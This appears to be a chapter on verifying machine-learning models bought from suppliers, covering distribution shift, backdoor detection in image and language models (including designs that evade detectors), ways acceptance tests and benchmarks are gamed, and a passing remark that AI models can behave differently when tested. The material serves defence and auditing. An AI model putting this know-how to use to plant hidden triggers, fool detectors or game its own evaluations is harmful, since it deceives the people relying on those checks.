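Other experiments gave more favourable results. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to modern neural networks, and measured each model's accuracy on the distribution it was trained for and on a shifted one. For many shifts, when the two accuracies were plotted against each other, the points lay almost exactly on a line. The table gives R², the share of the variation in accuracy on the shifted distribution that the line accounts for.

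| Original and new inputs | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, then a newly collected set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10), then a newly collected set | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| Satellite images, then images from later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, then other camera locations: models pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| The same shift: models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

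With an R² of 0.995, the line typically predicts the new accuracies to within about 0.7 points if their standard deviation is 10 points. General bounds based on the distance between two distributions would allow far more variation.

The lines did not mean that accuracy stayed the same. Models usually did worse on the new inputs, but by a predictable amount. The relation is straightest on a scale that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. Miller and colleagues showed how it can arise in a simplified setting, in which the inputs of each class form a bell-shaped cloud and the shift moves the clouds in a random direction. For linear classifiers with many input values,

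Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ s × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution and s depends on the shift. If s is 0.7, as in one of their simulations, a model with 95% accuracy on the old inputs gets about 87.5% on the new ones, and a model with 98% gets about 92.5%. The result requires the direction of the shift to be unrelated to the model. If someone who knows the model chooses the direction, the relation can break down.

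This is compatible with what D'Amour and colleagues found. Miller and colleagues compared models of very different quality, and a line can fit such a wide range well even if models with nearly equal scores differ unpredictably. When a requester chooses between three suppliers whose models all score about 98%, the models fall within a narrow part of the line, where the old score is least useful.

For some shifts, a line relating accuracy on the original data to accuracy on the shifted data fit poorly. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to the CIFAR-10 photographs, R² was 0.44, though it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical pattern as the photographs. On tissue slides from a hospital that was not in the training data, models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

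Later work suggests that the choice of benchmarks makes the relation look more general than it is. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that popular benchmarks lack the shifts that would hurt models relying on shortcuts. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched the new data and found coherent groups of examples for which the relation does not hold, although it holds on average. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) showed that wrong labels combined with irrelevant input features can reverse the relation, so that models with better old scores do worse on the new inputs. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studied changes in the mix of data sources and found that a model's old score for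 its worst group poorly predicted its new one, but the comparison used only five training runs, too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

### Predicting accuracy without new labels

A requester that has photographs of snow-covered signs but no labels for them could try to estimate a model's accuracy with a method from *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022). The method measures how often pairs of models give the same answer on the old inputs and on the new ones, which requires no labels. If agreement and accuracy follow similar lines, the requester can use the agreement line to predict accuracy on the new inputs.

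In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten such methods on 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. They counted a method as effective on a dataset if the rank correlation between its ordering of the models and the correct one was above 0.7. Most methods did well on CIFAR photographs with artificial damage such as blur and noise, but many failed on natural shifts.

The agreement method did better than that overall result suggests, passing the 0.7 mark on 20 of the 29 datasets. Its correlation was 0.996 on the newly collected ImageNet photographs, but −0.64 on the tissue slides, where it tended to rank the worse models higher. It also failed on all three datasets that tested a subgroup for which a shortcut gives the wrong answer. In one of these, the training photographs showed mostly blond women and dark-haired men, and the test photographs showed blond men. Yu and colleagues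 suggest that models make confident errors in such cases, which makes methods that rely on confidence unreliable. Two of the other methods ranked the models in nearly reverse order, with rank correlations of −0.92 and −0.83.

Even with a correct ranking, a requester knows only which of several models is likely to do best, and that model may still be too inaccurate to use. To predict its accuracy from the old score, the car maker needs a line fitted to comparable models on the same kind of shift, which usually requires that somebody has already labelled snow photographs.

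Such a line is most useful for setting the acceptance rule. Suppose earlier models followed the formula above with s = 0.7, and the car maker needs 95% accuracy in snow. It should require about 99.1% on clear photographs, because a model that just reaches 98% there would probably get only about 92.5% in snow. A new supplier's model might not follow the line, but testing it on a small labelled sample would reveal a large departure. On 50 snow photographs, a model with 95% accuracy gets about 47 right, and one with 50% accuracy gets about 25.

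## Experiments on detecting deliberately altered models

In an early experiment on outsourced training, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017, *BadNets*) altered a network that recognises US traffic signs so that it read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when the sign carried a marker such as a yellow Post-it note. On unmarked signs, its accuracy dropped by less than 1%. They assumed that the requester would rely on an ordinary challenge test, and so would normally have accepted this model. Even after they retrained an altered network to recognise Swedish signs, it did 25% worse on average when the marker was present.

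Gu and colleagues hoped their results would lead to tools for inspecting networks. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical tool can find every backdoor, but one that finds the kinds people commonly plant would still help a requester. Researchers test such a detector on a pool of clean and altered models, hiding which is which, and count how many altered models it flags and how many clean ones it flags by mistake.

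### Blind tests in the TrojAI programme

IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran experiments of this kind on a large scale in a programme called TrojAI, which began in 2020. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a pool of 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from tiny malware detectors to language models with 9 billion weights. The programme assumed a customer who has bought a model from an outside developer and has to check it before use.

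In each round, the testers released some labelled models so that research teams could develop detectors. The teams submitted their detectors as software, and NIST, the US standards institute, ran them offline on models the teams had never seen. Teams could submit again about every 12 hours, so they might have gradually adapted their detectors to these hidden models. To check for this, the testers kept another set of models in reserve. In the image round they examined, detectors did not do noticeably better on the hidden models than on the reserve set, so there was little sign of such adaptation.

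The teams mainly used two approaches. In *trigger inversion*, the detector searches for a small change to the input that reliably switches the model's answer to one class. This takes a lot of computing, but it can give the requester a suspicious pattern to test. *Weight analysis* calculates statistics for each layer's weights, such as their average and extremes, without running the model. A classifier then decides whether these statistics look more like those of clean or altered models. This is fast, but someone must first train the classifier on labelled clean and altered models of the same kind.

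The table gives the AUC for some of the later rounds, here measuring how well a detector ranks altered models above clean ones.

| Models in the round | Trigger inversion | Weight statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection in photographs, 2023 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Agents crossing a lava grid, 2023 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| The same task with randomised grids, 2023 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Android malware detection, 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
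| Detection of malware network traffic, 2024 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

A requester needs to know what share of backdoored models a detector would catch at a tolerable rate of false alarms, and even a detector with a high AUC can miss many of them. Suppose the scores of clean and altered models follow bell curves of equal width, and the requester sets the threshold to flag 5% of clean models. A detector with an AUC of 0.99 then catches about 95% of the altered models. One with an AUC of 0.91, which trigger inversion achieved in the first image round, catches about 60%, and one with an AUC of 0.72 catches about 21%.

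### False alarms and unfamiliar models

False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. A clean model that often confuses two classes can look as if someone planted the confusion. Clean models can also learn shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit some of these much like a planted backdoor. The testers tried to limit such cases by using accurate models that were hard to mislead with small changes to their inputs. A requester that receives a clean but mediocre model will therefore probably get more false alarms than the testers did.

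Detectors also tended to work best in the round they were built for. When the testers ran detectors from three image rounds on models from the other rounds, several that had done well in their own round did poorly. With each round, one group of teams produced detectors that worked better on other rounds' models. Reese and colleagues found that many detectors across the programme worked well on different architectures and source datasets but were extremely sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. This is awkward for a requester, because honest suppliers choose these settings themselves.

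One weight-based detector had an AUC of 0.96 to 1.00 on traffic-sign models that started from published networks, but only 0.54, close to chance, on small digit-recognition networks that started from random weights. The hidden units of networks trained from random weights can end up in any order, so weights at the same position in two files can have unrelated functions. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them raised the AUC to 0.87 on the digit networks, but lowered it from 1.00 to 0.80 on one type of traffic-sign model.

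Four teams had a perfect AUC of 1.00 in a language-model round in 2024, but the test set contained only 12 models. The backdoors were also fairly easy to find, because an altered model tended to complete the whole trigger phrase once it had the first word. In addition, the testers had included only backdoors that worked at least 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the same four detectors' results varied widely, and the worst did no better than guessing. A less reliable backdoor can still be useful to an attacker who can try it many times. In a round on question-answering models, however, less reliable backdoors typically lowered the AUC by less than 0.05.

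A requester that finds a backdoor can reject the model or try to repair it. To score a repair, the programme multiplied the share of the backdoor's success that it removed by the share of the model's ordinary performance that it kept, so a perfect repair would score 1. The best method for image classifiers scored above 0.9, but by late December 2024 the best entry for language models had reached only 0.52. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem, so rejecting the model is safer if the requester can get another.

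### Feeding random numbers into the end of the model

*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, May 2026) introduces HTell, a detector for image classifiers that needs only the delivered model. An image classifier has a large first part that turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a small last part, the head, that turns those numbers into a score for each class. HTell feeds random numbers directly into the head. In a clean model, the scores should be spread fairly evenly over the classes. The backdoors that Yu and colleagues studied tend to make the head favour the attacker's chosen class over an unusually wide range of inputs, so that class gets abnormally high scores. HTell can therefore also identify which class the attacker chose.

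The requester needs no pictures, labelled models or knowledge of the attack, but it needs more than black-box access because it has to insert numbers partway through the model. An online service that accepts only pictures would not allow this.

Yu and colleagues tested HTell on more than 6,000 backdoored models and over 700 clean ones, covering 14 architectures and 21 types of attack. It detected 99.03% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.11% of the clean ones. It took about 13 milliseconds per model, which was more than 30,000 times faster than the search-based detectors they compared it with.

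These rates are averages over all the architectures, and the method has to be adapted to the architecture. The numbers entering the head are never negative in some networks but can have either sign in others, so Yu and colleagues draw the random numbers from a different distribution for each group. Some designs need further exceptions. Before relying on HTell for a new design, a requester should run it on several clean models of that design to see how often it raises a false alarm.

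Even a 2% false-alarm rate matters if few suppliers cheat. Nearly nine in ten models in this pool had backdoors, so almost every flag was correct. But if only one in 100 delivered models had such a backdoor, about 32% of flagged models would have one. If only one in 1,000 did, the share would be under 5%.

A car maker whose model is flagged should therefore look for further evidence before accusing its supplier. Since HTell identifies a suspicious class, the car maker could then run the slower trigger search on that class alone. If the search finds a small mark that makes the model read stop signs as speed-limit signs, the car maker has good reason to reject the model, whether the supplier planted the flaw or it arose by accident.

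### Comparing the model with trusted reference models

Some backdoors have no small mark to search for. In a *semantic backdoor*, natural pictures of something outside the model's task set off the hidden behaviour. For example, a model meant to recognise animals and vehicles might classify fruit as a horse. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, propose that a consumer-protection authority check suppliers for such backdoors by posing as an ordinary customer:

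1. The authority chooses a dataset and a complete training recipe, and trains 14 clean models and 14 models with semantic backdoors of its own.
2. It orders a model from the supplier, with the same data and recipe.
3. It runs the delivered model and the clean reference models on the same pictures and measures how much their outputs differ.
4. It treats the delivered model as altered if the median difference exceeds a threshold. It chooses the threshold that best separates its own clean and altered models.

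The clean reference models differ only in their random seeds, so they show how much variation to expect from an honest supplier. The authority does not need to guess which pictures the supplier used for its backdoor.

To test the method, Berta and colleagues classified each of the 28 reference models with the help of the other 27. They report a score called Youden's J:

J = detection rate − false-alarm rate

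A perfect detector has a J of 1, and guessing gives 0 on average. If half the models are clean, the share of correct decisions is (J + 1)/2. With ordinary test pictures, J ranged from 0.86 to 1.00 on six pools built from two image datasets, or 26 to 28 correct decisions out of 28. A detector designed to find small trigger patterns scored 0.36 on one of these pools and no better than guessing on the other five.

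Even 28 correct decisions out of 28 show only that the method is right more than 90% of the time, with 95% confidence. Berta and colleagues also chose their preferred way of measuring differences after comparing 100 variants on four of the pools, so these scores are probably somewhat too high.

They then trained new reference pools for three other architectures. J was 1.00 for two of them and 0.86 for the third. Results on other datasets were weaker, at 0.43 for dog breeds and 0.50 for faces. Using different pictures for the comparison raised these scores to 0.79 and 0.71, but the best pictures differed between the two datasets. The authority can test which pictures work best on its reference models before it orders anything.

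A supplier who knows the method can make detection harder. In a mixed pool that included backdoors designed to evade the comparison, J with ordinary test pictures fell to 0.48. The best result, 0.72 (43 correct decisions out of 50), used pictures that a program had generated from the suspect model and required 180 reference models. With 28 reference models, the average was 0.68.

The comparison can also flag a supplier who planted nothing. Berta and colleagues warn that a supplier who cut costs by training for less time than agreed could easily trigger a false alarm. They argue, reasonably, that an authority would want to know about this too, but the authority could not tell from the flag alone which problem it had found.

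They estimate that the method takes about a hundred times the resources needed to train one model. A single requester would rarely find this worthwhile, since it could use one of its clean reference models instead. An authority could reuse the reference pool to test many suppliers, as long as the task stayed secret. But it could not use the method if suppliers train on private data, because it could not train comparable models. A pass is also only indirect evidence about the models a supplier delivers to other customers, and a supplier who suspects a test can deliver a clean model.

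### Comparing fine-tuned weights with clean ones

Suppliers of language models often take a published model and fine-tune it, or train it further for a particular task. A requester that knows which model the supplier started from can calculate exactly how the weights changed. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, uses these changes to find a backdoor's trigger words without running the delivered model. The requester needs the original model and about half a dozen clean versions of it, which can be fine-tuned for other tasks.

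The method gives every word or word fragment k in the model's vocabulary a score. Let ΔW be the difference between a set of weights in the delivered model and the same weights in a trusted reference, and let x(k) be the list of numbers that represents k when it reaches those weights. The size of the resulting change is

σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

Ranking words by σ does not work well, because fine-tuning tends to affect the same words whatever the task. For two unrelated clean models, the σ scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measures how unusual each score is compared with clean models:

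z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the same measurement among the clean models. The method reports the word with the highest z found anywhere in the early layers.

In November 2026, Khilar reported that this method had identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models tested, choosing each time from about 50,000 candidates. The models were built on two different architectures. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", for example, the method returned "ledger". A requester can then test the model with likely phrases containing that word, which gives much stronger evidence than a suspicious score.

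The same scores can show whether a model has a backdoor. Khilar set the threshold at the highest score among clean models set aside for this purpose. All the backdoored models exceeded it, but so did two of six other clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms without missing any backdoors. But zero false alarms in six clean models is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 39%.

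On the architecture used to develop the method, backdoored models scored 2.2 to 12.3 times the threshold. On a third architecture, they scored only 1.3 to 4.5 times the threshold, which depended on a single clean model. All these models had at most about half a billion weights and were trained on the same artificial task. Backdoors may be harder to detect in larger models. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion, and the TrojAI teams also found weight analysis less effective on large models.

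Khilar also tested the method against backdoors designed to evade it. The method never named the trigger in one group of 16 models or in another group of eight. In the group of eight, the backdoors worked in every trial and ordinary accuracy was unchanged. The trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the method examined, but other words had higher overall scores. Reporting several candidates might identify the trigger, though Khilar has not measured how many false alarms this would cause.

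### Why the detectors do not contradict the proofs

A detector that catches 99% of backdoored models is consistent with the proofs that a supplier can hide a backdoor from every practical test, because the proofs show only that some backdoors are undetectable. The experiments show that many others can be found.

Khilar suggests a reason for the difference. In the proofs, the supplier constructs the weights specifically to hide the backdoor, whereas in Khilar's experiments the model learned its backdoor from doctored training examples. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that if ordinary training can teach a model to recognise a trigger, then recognising it cannot be a very hard problem, and someone with the weights should be able to reconstruct the trigger. This may explain why detectors do well on backdoors learned this way, but it offers a requester little reassurance, because a dishonest supplier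 does not have to use ordinary training.

These detectors would do no better than a challenge test against an undetectable backdoor. If HTell flags 2% of honestly trained models of a given kind, it will also flag about 2% of models of that kind that have an undetectable backdoor, so the requester can't learn from a clean result whether a model has one.

Suppose the car maker thinks there is a 1% chance that its supplier planted a backdoor, and HTell does not flag the model. If HTell would catch any backdoor the supplier might have planted 99% of the time, the chance falls to about 0.01%. If half of the original 1% is the chance of a backdoor that HTell cannot detect, the total falls only to about 0.5%. The car maker cannot learn from the published detection rates which assumption is closer to the truth, because researchers choose which backdoors to put in their pools.

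Running more detectors would help with the detectable half. Reese and colleagues found that combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from one team. But the remaining 0.5% would hardly change, however many detectors the car maker ran.

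## How acceptance tests are gamed: evidence from benchmarks, competitions and markets

A supplier that only wants to be paid for a mediocre model can game the acceptance test without hiding anything in the model. It can obtain the test answers, take the test repeatedly, or deliver a different model from the one it tested. Requesters rarely publish what happened in their own acceptance tests, so most of the evidence comes from competitions, markets and public benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their models.

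### Leakage

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. OpenAI published it in August 2024, and developers widely used it to show how well their models write software. A model receives the description of a fault and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check whether the model's change works.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark in February 2026 because of leakage and faulty tests (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). The company had its model GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. All three could reproduce the original programmers' fix or the problem's exact wording for at least some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's reference number.

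Engineers also examined 138 problems that an earlier model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many of the hidden tests required details that the description did not mention, such as a particular function name. These tests were hard to pass from the description alone, so leaked knowledge was especially valuable. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 percentage points to its score on this benchmark. In one case, its written reasoning showed that it had learned the name of a required parameter from the software's release notes.

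This does not show that any developer cheated. The problems and their fixes were on public websites, where developers collect training data, so a supplier can train on a test without intending to.

If a road-sign model with a true accuracy of 95% has memorised 600 of the car maker's 1,000 challenge photographs, it will get those 600 right and about 380 of the other 400, so it will score about 98% on the acceptance test. On 1,000 newly taken photographs it would score about 95%, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce.

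A lower score on new examples may, however, mean that the new examples are harder, so it does not prove leakage. On newly collected test sets, models' accuracy fell by 3–15% for CIFAR-10 and by 11–14% for ImageNet. According to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), differences between the old and new pictures largely explain these drops. A car maker that suspects leakage should therefore take old and new photographs from the same pool and release only some of them for the first test.

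OpenAI recommends putting published tests behind passwords and marking them with canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that let developers filter the files out of their training data. Canary strings work only if the supplier cooperates. A requester is better protected if it never publishes its challenge set, but if it runs the test through the supplier's online service, the supplier still receives the photographs before the next attempt.

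Keeping a test secret also doesn't correct its flaws. OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark in which it had found less leakage. The best score on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited those problems too, estimated that about 30% were broken, and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Some of the tests checked so little that incomplete fixes could pass.

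### Repeated attempts and the Ladder

A supplier can also learn from its scores. The 4.3-point error margin for a test of 1,000 examples applies to a single model. For k models that the supplier chose before seeing any scores, Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the bound

P(at least one score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k exp(−2nε²)

Setting this to 5% gives

ε = √(ln(40k) / 2n)

With 1,000 examples, the margin is 4.3 points for one model, 6.4 for a hundred and 8.0 for ten thousand. It grows slowly because the number of models, k, appears only inside a logarithm.

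The formula fails if the supplier uses earlier scores to design later models. Suppose a road-sign model is always right on 90% of photographs. On the other 10%, it narrows the sign down to two candidates and picks the right one half the time, so its true accuracy is 95%. The supplier submits 200 versions that differ only in the arbitrary rule each uses to choose between the two candidates. A version that scores above average must have been lucky on the challenge set's doubtful photographs, of which there are about 100. The supplier then combines all 200 rules by majority vote, reversing those that scored below average. The combined model gets about 87 of the 100 doubtful photographs right and scores about 98.7%, but its accuracy on new photographs is still 95%. The supplier can do this without seeing any of the challenge photographs. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes the general attack,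 in which the possible gain grows with the square root of the ratio of tries to examples.

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to limit what participants in a competition can learn from their scores. The organiser chooses a step size η, such as one percentage point, and handles each submission as follows:

1. Calculate the submission's error rate on the test set.
2. Compare it with the participant's best published error rate.
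3. If the new rate is lower by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and publish it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

In the attack above, most versions differ from one another by only a few photographs, so the supplier would usually see the same number repeated and could not tell which versions had been lucky. The proof counts everything a participant could possibly learn. Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so there can be only about 1/η improvements. The whole history of a contest follows from when these happened and what their values were, which leaves a limited number of models the participant could have ended up submitting. Blum and Hardt apply the bound for models chosen in advance to all of them at once. The resulting error is at most on the order of

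(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

whereas the error of ordinary scoring can grow with √k.

The guarantee is weak for a test of ordinary size. With 100 tries and 1,000 examples, the best choice of η leaves a margin of about 33 points, and 100,000 examples reduce it to about 7. The Ladder performed much better than this guarantee in Blum and Hardt's experiments. Under a deliberate attack, ordinary scores quickly became unreliable, while the Ladder's had only a small bias. On real competition entries, the two methods gave very similar rankings. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved the guarantee's exponent from 1/3 to 0.4 by adding randomness.

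A participant with several accounts gets several sets of scores. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data that guarantees a given accuracy then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A requester would have the same problem with one supplier that bids under several company names.

A car maker that has to accept only one model can use an even simpler rule and answer "fail" until a version passes, then stop. Because the supplier hears only "fail" until then, it could have written down its whole sequence of submissions beforehand. The bound for models chosen in advance therefore applies, and the margin for 100 tries is 6.4 points. Using about 2,250 photographs instead of 1,000 would bring the margin back to 4.3 points.

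### Why competitions show so little overfitting

People have reused many test sets for years without much visible harm. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, shows contestants their scores on one part of the test data and uses another part for the final ranking. A 2019 study by Roelofs and colleagues compared the two scores across about a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, according to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021). *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) notes that the public ranking, based on the scores contestants see, was also a remarkably good guide to the final one, even though thousands of teams can take part in one competition.

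In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested the idea that successful methods are usually simple enough to describe in a few words and so cannot contain much information about a particular test set. They had AI agents develop models for eight tasks using scores on a validation set. Another AI agent summarised each method in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words), and a fresh agent rebuilt the model from that summary and the training data. The rebuilt models largely matched the originals. Agents that learned only whether each model had beaten their previous best did as well as agents that saw full scores. With 5,000 test examples, 50 tries and at most seven improvements, this one-bit version of the Ladder guarantees a margin of 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh.

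These agents were told to try a range of approaches. When Bertran and colleagues instead gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation result by any means, 38 of 102 models did over 10% better on that data than on data the agents had not seen. When new agents rebuilt the models from short summaries, the false gains disappeared.

A supplier's incentives are closer to those in the second experiment. Kaggle awards its prizes on the hidden part of the data, so a contestant who overfits to the public part only hurts their own chances. A supplier who is paid for its score on the challenge set has no such reason to avoid overfitting. The Kaggle results are good evidence that people who want a model to work can reuse a test many times without making it unreliable, but they provide little evidence about people who only want to pass. A car maker could copy Kaggle's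 arrangement by giving the supplier detailed scores on one set of photographs and basing payment on another set, which it uses only once.

### Picking the best of many private versions

A requester that runs every test itself at least knows how many attempts the supplier made. On a public leaderboard, a developer may be able to test versions privately and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that developers were doing this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private versions that Meta tested there before releasing its Llama 4 models.

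Suppose a supplier has 27 road-sign models, each with a true accuracy of 97.5%. Each has about an 18% chance of getting at least 980 of 1,000 photographs right. If their errors were independent, at least one would score that high more than 99% of the time. Versions of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real advantage of having many to choose from would be smaller, but the requester could not calculate it without knowing how many versions the supplier had tried.

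LMArena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, replied that any developer could test as many models as it liked, so those who tested fewer had not been treated unfairly. It also objected to treating the versions as equally good, because a developer who picks the best of several truly different models ends up with a better model. Both sides have a point, because the winning score reflects both quality and luck, and only a new test can separate them. A requester should therefore test the chosen version on a fresh challenge set and ignore the score that led the supplier to choose it.

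### Delivering a different model from the one tested

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a Chatbot Arena score that put the model in second place. Meta's announcement mentioned that the score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version people could download was a different model, and it ranked 32nd when LMArena added it to the leaderboard. A requester who had chosen Llama 4 Maverick for its advertised ranking would have received a model that was much less popular with voters.

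A requester that receives the weights can prevent this by running the challenge test on the delivered file. If the test was run before delivery, the requester can check that the tested and delivered files have the same hash. Neither method works for an online service, because the provider can change the model at any time.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights Meta had published. For 11 of 31 services, the answers followed a detectably different distribution. The providers may not have been dishonest, since compressing a model to save memory or using different settings can also change its answers. But customers of those services were not getting exactly the model that other people had evaluated.

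Providers who want to avoid detection can make such audits much harder. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that tests based only on the text of the answers are poor at detecting a compressed version of the promised model, or a provider who substitutes a cheaper model for only some requests. Suppose the promised model answers 95% of questions correctly and the cheaper one 90%, and the provider uses the cheaper one for a fifth of requests. Average accuracy falls to 94%, and a customer would need about 5,600 labelled questions to tell 94% from 95% with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of missing the substitution. Comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to each word is more sensitive, but many services do not provide them.

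An auditor also has to disguise its test questions, because a provider that recognises them can answer them with the promised model and everything else with the cheaper one. Mixing questions with known answers into ordinary traffic makes the test harder to recognise.

### Choosing the sample that an auditor sees

Some audits use data that the audited company selects. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) studies how such a company could make a discriminatory model look fair. The auditor examines only the sample it receives, but a supervisory authority may later compare that sample with the company's full dataset, so the company wants a sample that passes the audit and still looks representative.

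The audit measures the disparate impact ratio, which for two groups is

(lower approval rate) / (higher approval rate)

A ratio of 1 means that men and women are approved at equal rates, and many rules require at least 0.8. Suppose a bank's model approves 50% of men and 35% of women, a ratio of 0.70. A random sample of 500 men and 500 women would contain about 250 approved men and 175 approved women. If the bank instead submits a sample with 237 approved men and 190 approved women, the ratio is 0.80 and the model passes. Each count is within 1.5 standard deviations of its expected value, so a standard statistical test on the approval rates would not flag the sample.

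Lafargue and colleagues show how to do this with the smallest possible change. One of their methods weights every record in the full dataset and draws the sample according to those weights. The weights bring the ratio up to the target while keeping the new distribution as close as possible to the original by a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Another method measures closeness by how far records would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

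To detect manipulation, they suggest that the authority draw many random samples from the full dataset, each the same size as the submitted sample, and measure how far each is from the full dataset. The submitted sample is suspicious if it is further away than 95% of these. Manipulation is easier to detect in larger samples. In the bank example, the same percentages would fail a test at the 95% level once the sample contained about 1,800 people.

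Even without this mathematics, a bank could draw random samples until one passes. With samples of 1,000, about one in 25 would show a ratio of at least 0.8. The best protection is for the auditor to draw the sample itself. A car maker should likewise choose its own challenge photographs rather than accept the supplier's selection, even if the supplier offers to show that the selection is representative.

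### Products that recognise the test

Lafargue and colleagues cite Volkswagen's emissions software as a reason not to rely on a company's good faith. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting about 482,000 diesel cars with software that detected the official laboratory test by monitoring steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. The software ran the full emission controls only during the test, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen later pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States.

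The laboratory measurements were accurate, so repeating them would only have confirmed the result. Researchers from West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with portable instruments on ordinary roads. The fraud depended on a published test procedure that looked nothing like normal driving. A secret challenge set is harder to recognise, but secrecy helps less if all its pictures share some feature that pictures in use lack, as the guardrails did in Santos-Grueiro's simulation. AI models can also behave differently during a test than in ordinary use.

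### When deception pays

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Model Trading with Verification under Information Asymmetry*, use game theory to work out how often a supplier would deceive a requester if both cared only about money. Their game has three stages:

1. The supplier advertises several models of different quality, each with a price.
2. The requester orders one of them, or none.
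3. The supplier delivers either the promised model or a worse one. Without knowing which, the requester decides whether to test it and how many right answers to demand.

Let p be the price, and let U_g and U_b be the values of the good and bad models to the requester. The test costs c, and the models pass it with probabilities δ_g and δ_b. A requester who does not test gains U − p, where U is the value of the model it receives. A requester who tests gains δ(U − p) − c on average, because it pays only if the model passes. The supplier earns the price minus the cost of the model, again only if the requester accepts. Li and colleagues show that a supplier who cheats will always deliver the cheapest model, because an intermediate one would cost more without earning enough extra.

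If testing costs more than p − U_b, the most it could save, the requester never tests and the supplier always cheats. If testing costs less than this but the bad model passes too often, the supplier still always cheats, and the requester rejects everything. In the remaining cases, neither side can settle on one choice, because a supplier who expected no test would cheat, a requester who expected cheating would test, a supplier who expected a test would be honest, and a requester who expected honesty would skip the test to save its cost. In equilibrium, both therefore choose at random, each with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing its behaviour.

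Let x be the probability that the supplier cheats. The requester gains as much from testing as from not testing when

x(1 − δ_b)(p − U_b) = (1 − x)(1 − δ_g)(U_g − p) + c

The left side is what the test saves by rejecting bad models. The right side is what it loses by rejecting good ones, plus its cost. Solving for x gives

x = [(1 − δ_g)(U_g − p) + c] / [(1 − δ_b)(p − U_b) + (1 − δ_g)(U_g − p)]

Suppose the car maker pays €100,000 for a model that would be worth €150,000 if good and €20,000 if bad, and a test costs €4,000. As before, a model must get 94% of answers right to pass, and a good model is 95% accurate while a bad one is 92% accurate. A test of 100 photographs accepts 77% of good models and 30% of bad ones, and the supplier cheats 23% of the time. A test of 1,000 photographs accepts 93% of good models and 1% of bad ones. If it also cost €4,000, the supplier would cheat 9% of the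 time, but if it cost €12,000, cheating would rise to about 19%. Cheating increases with the price of the test because the car maker will pay for a test only if it expects to catch enough bad models.

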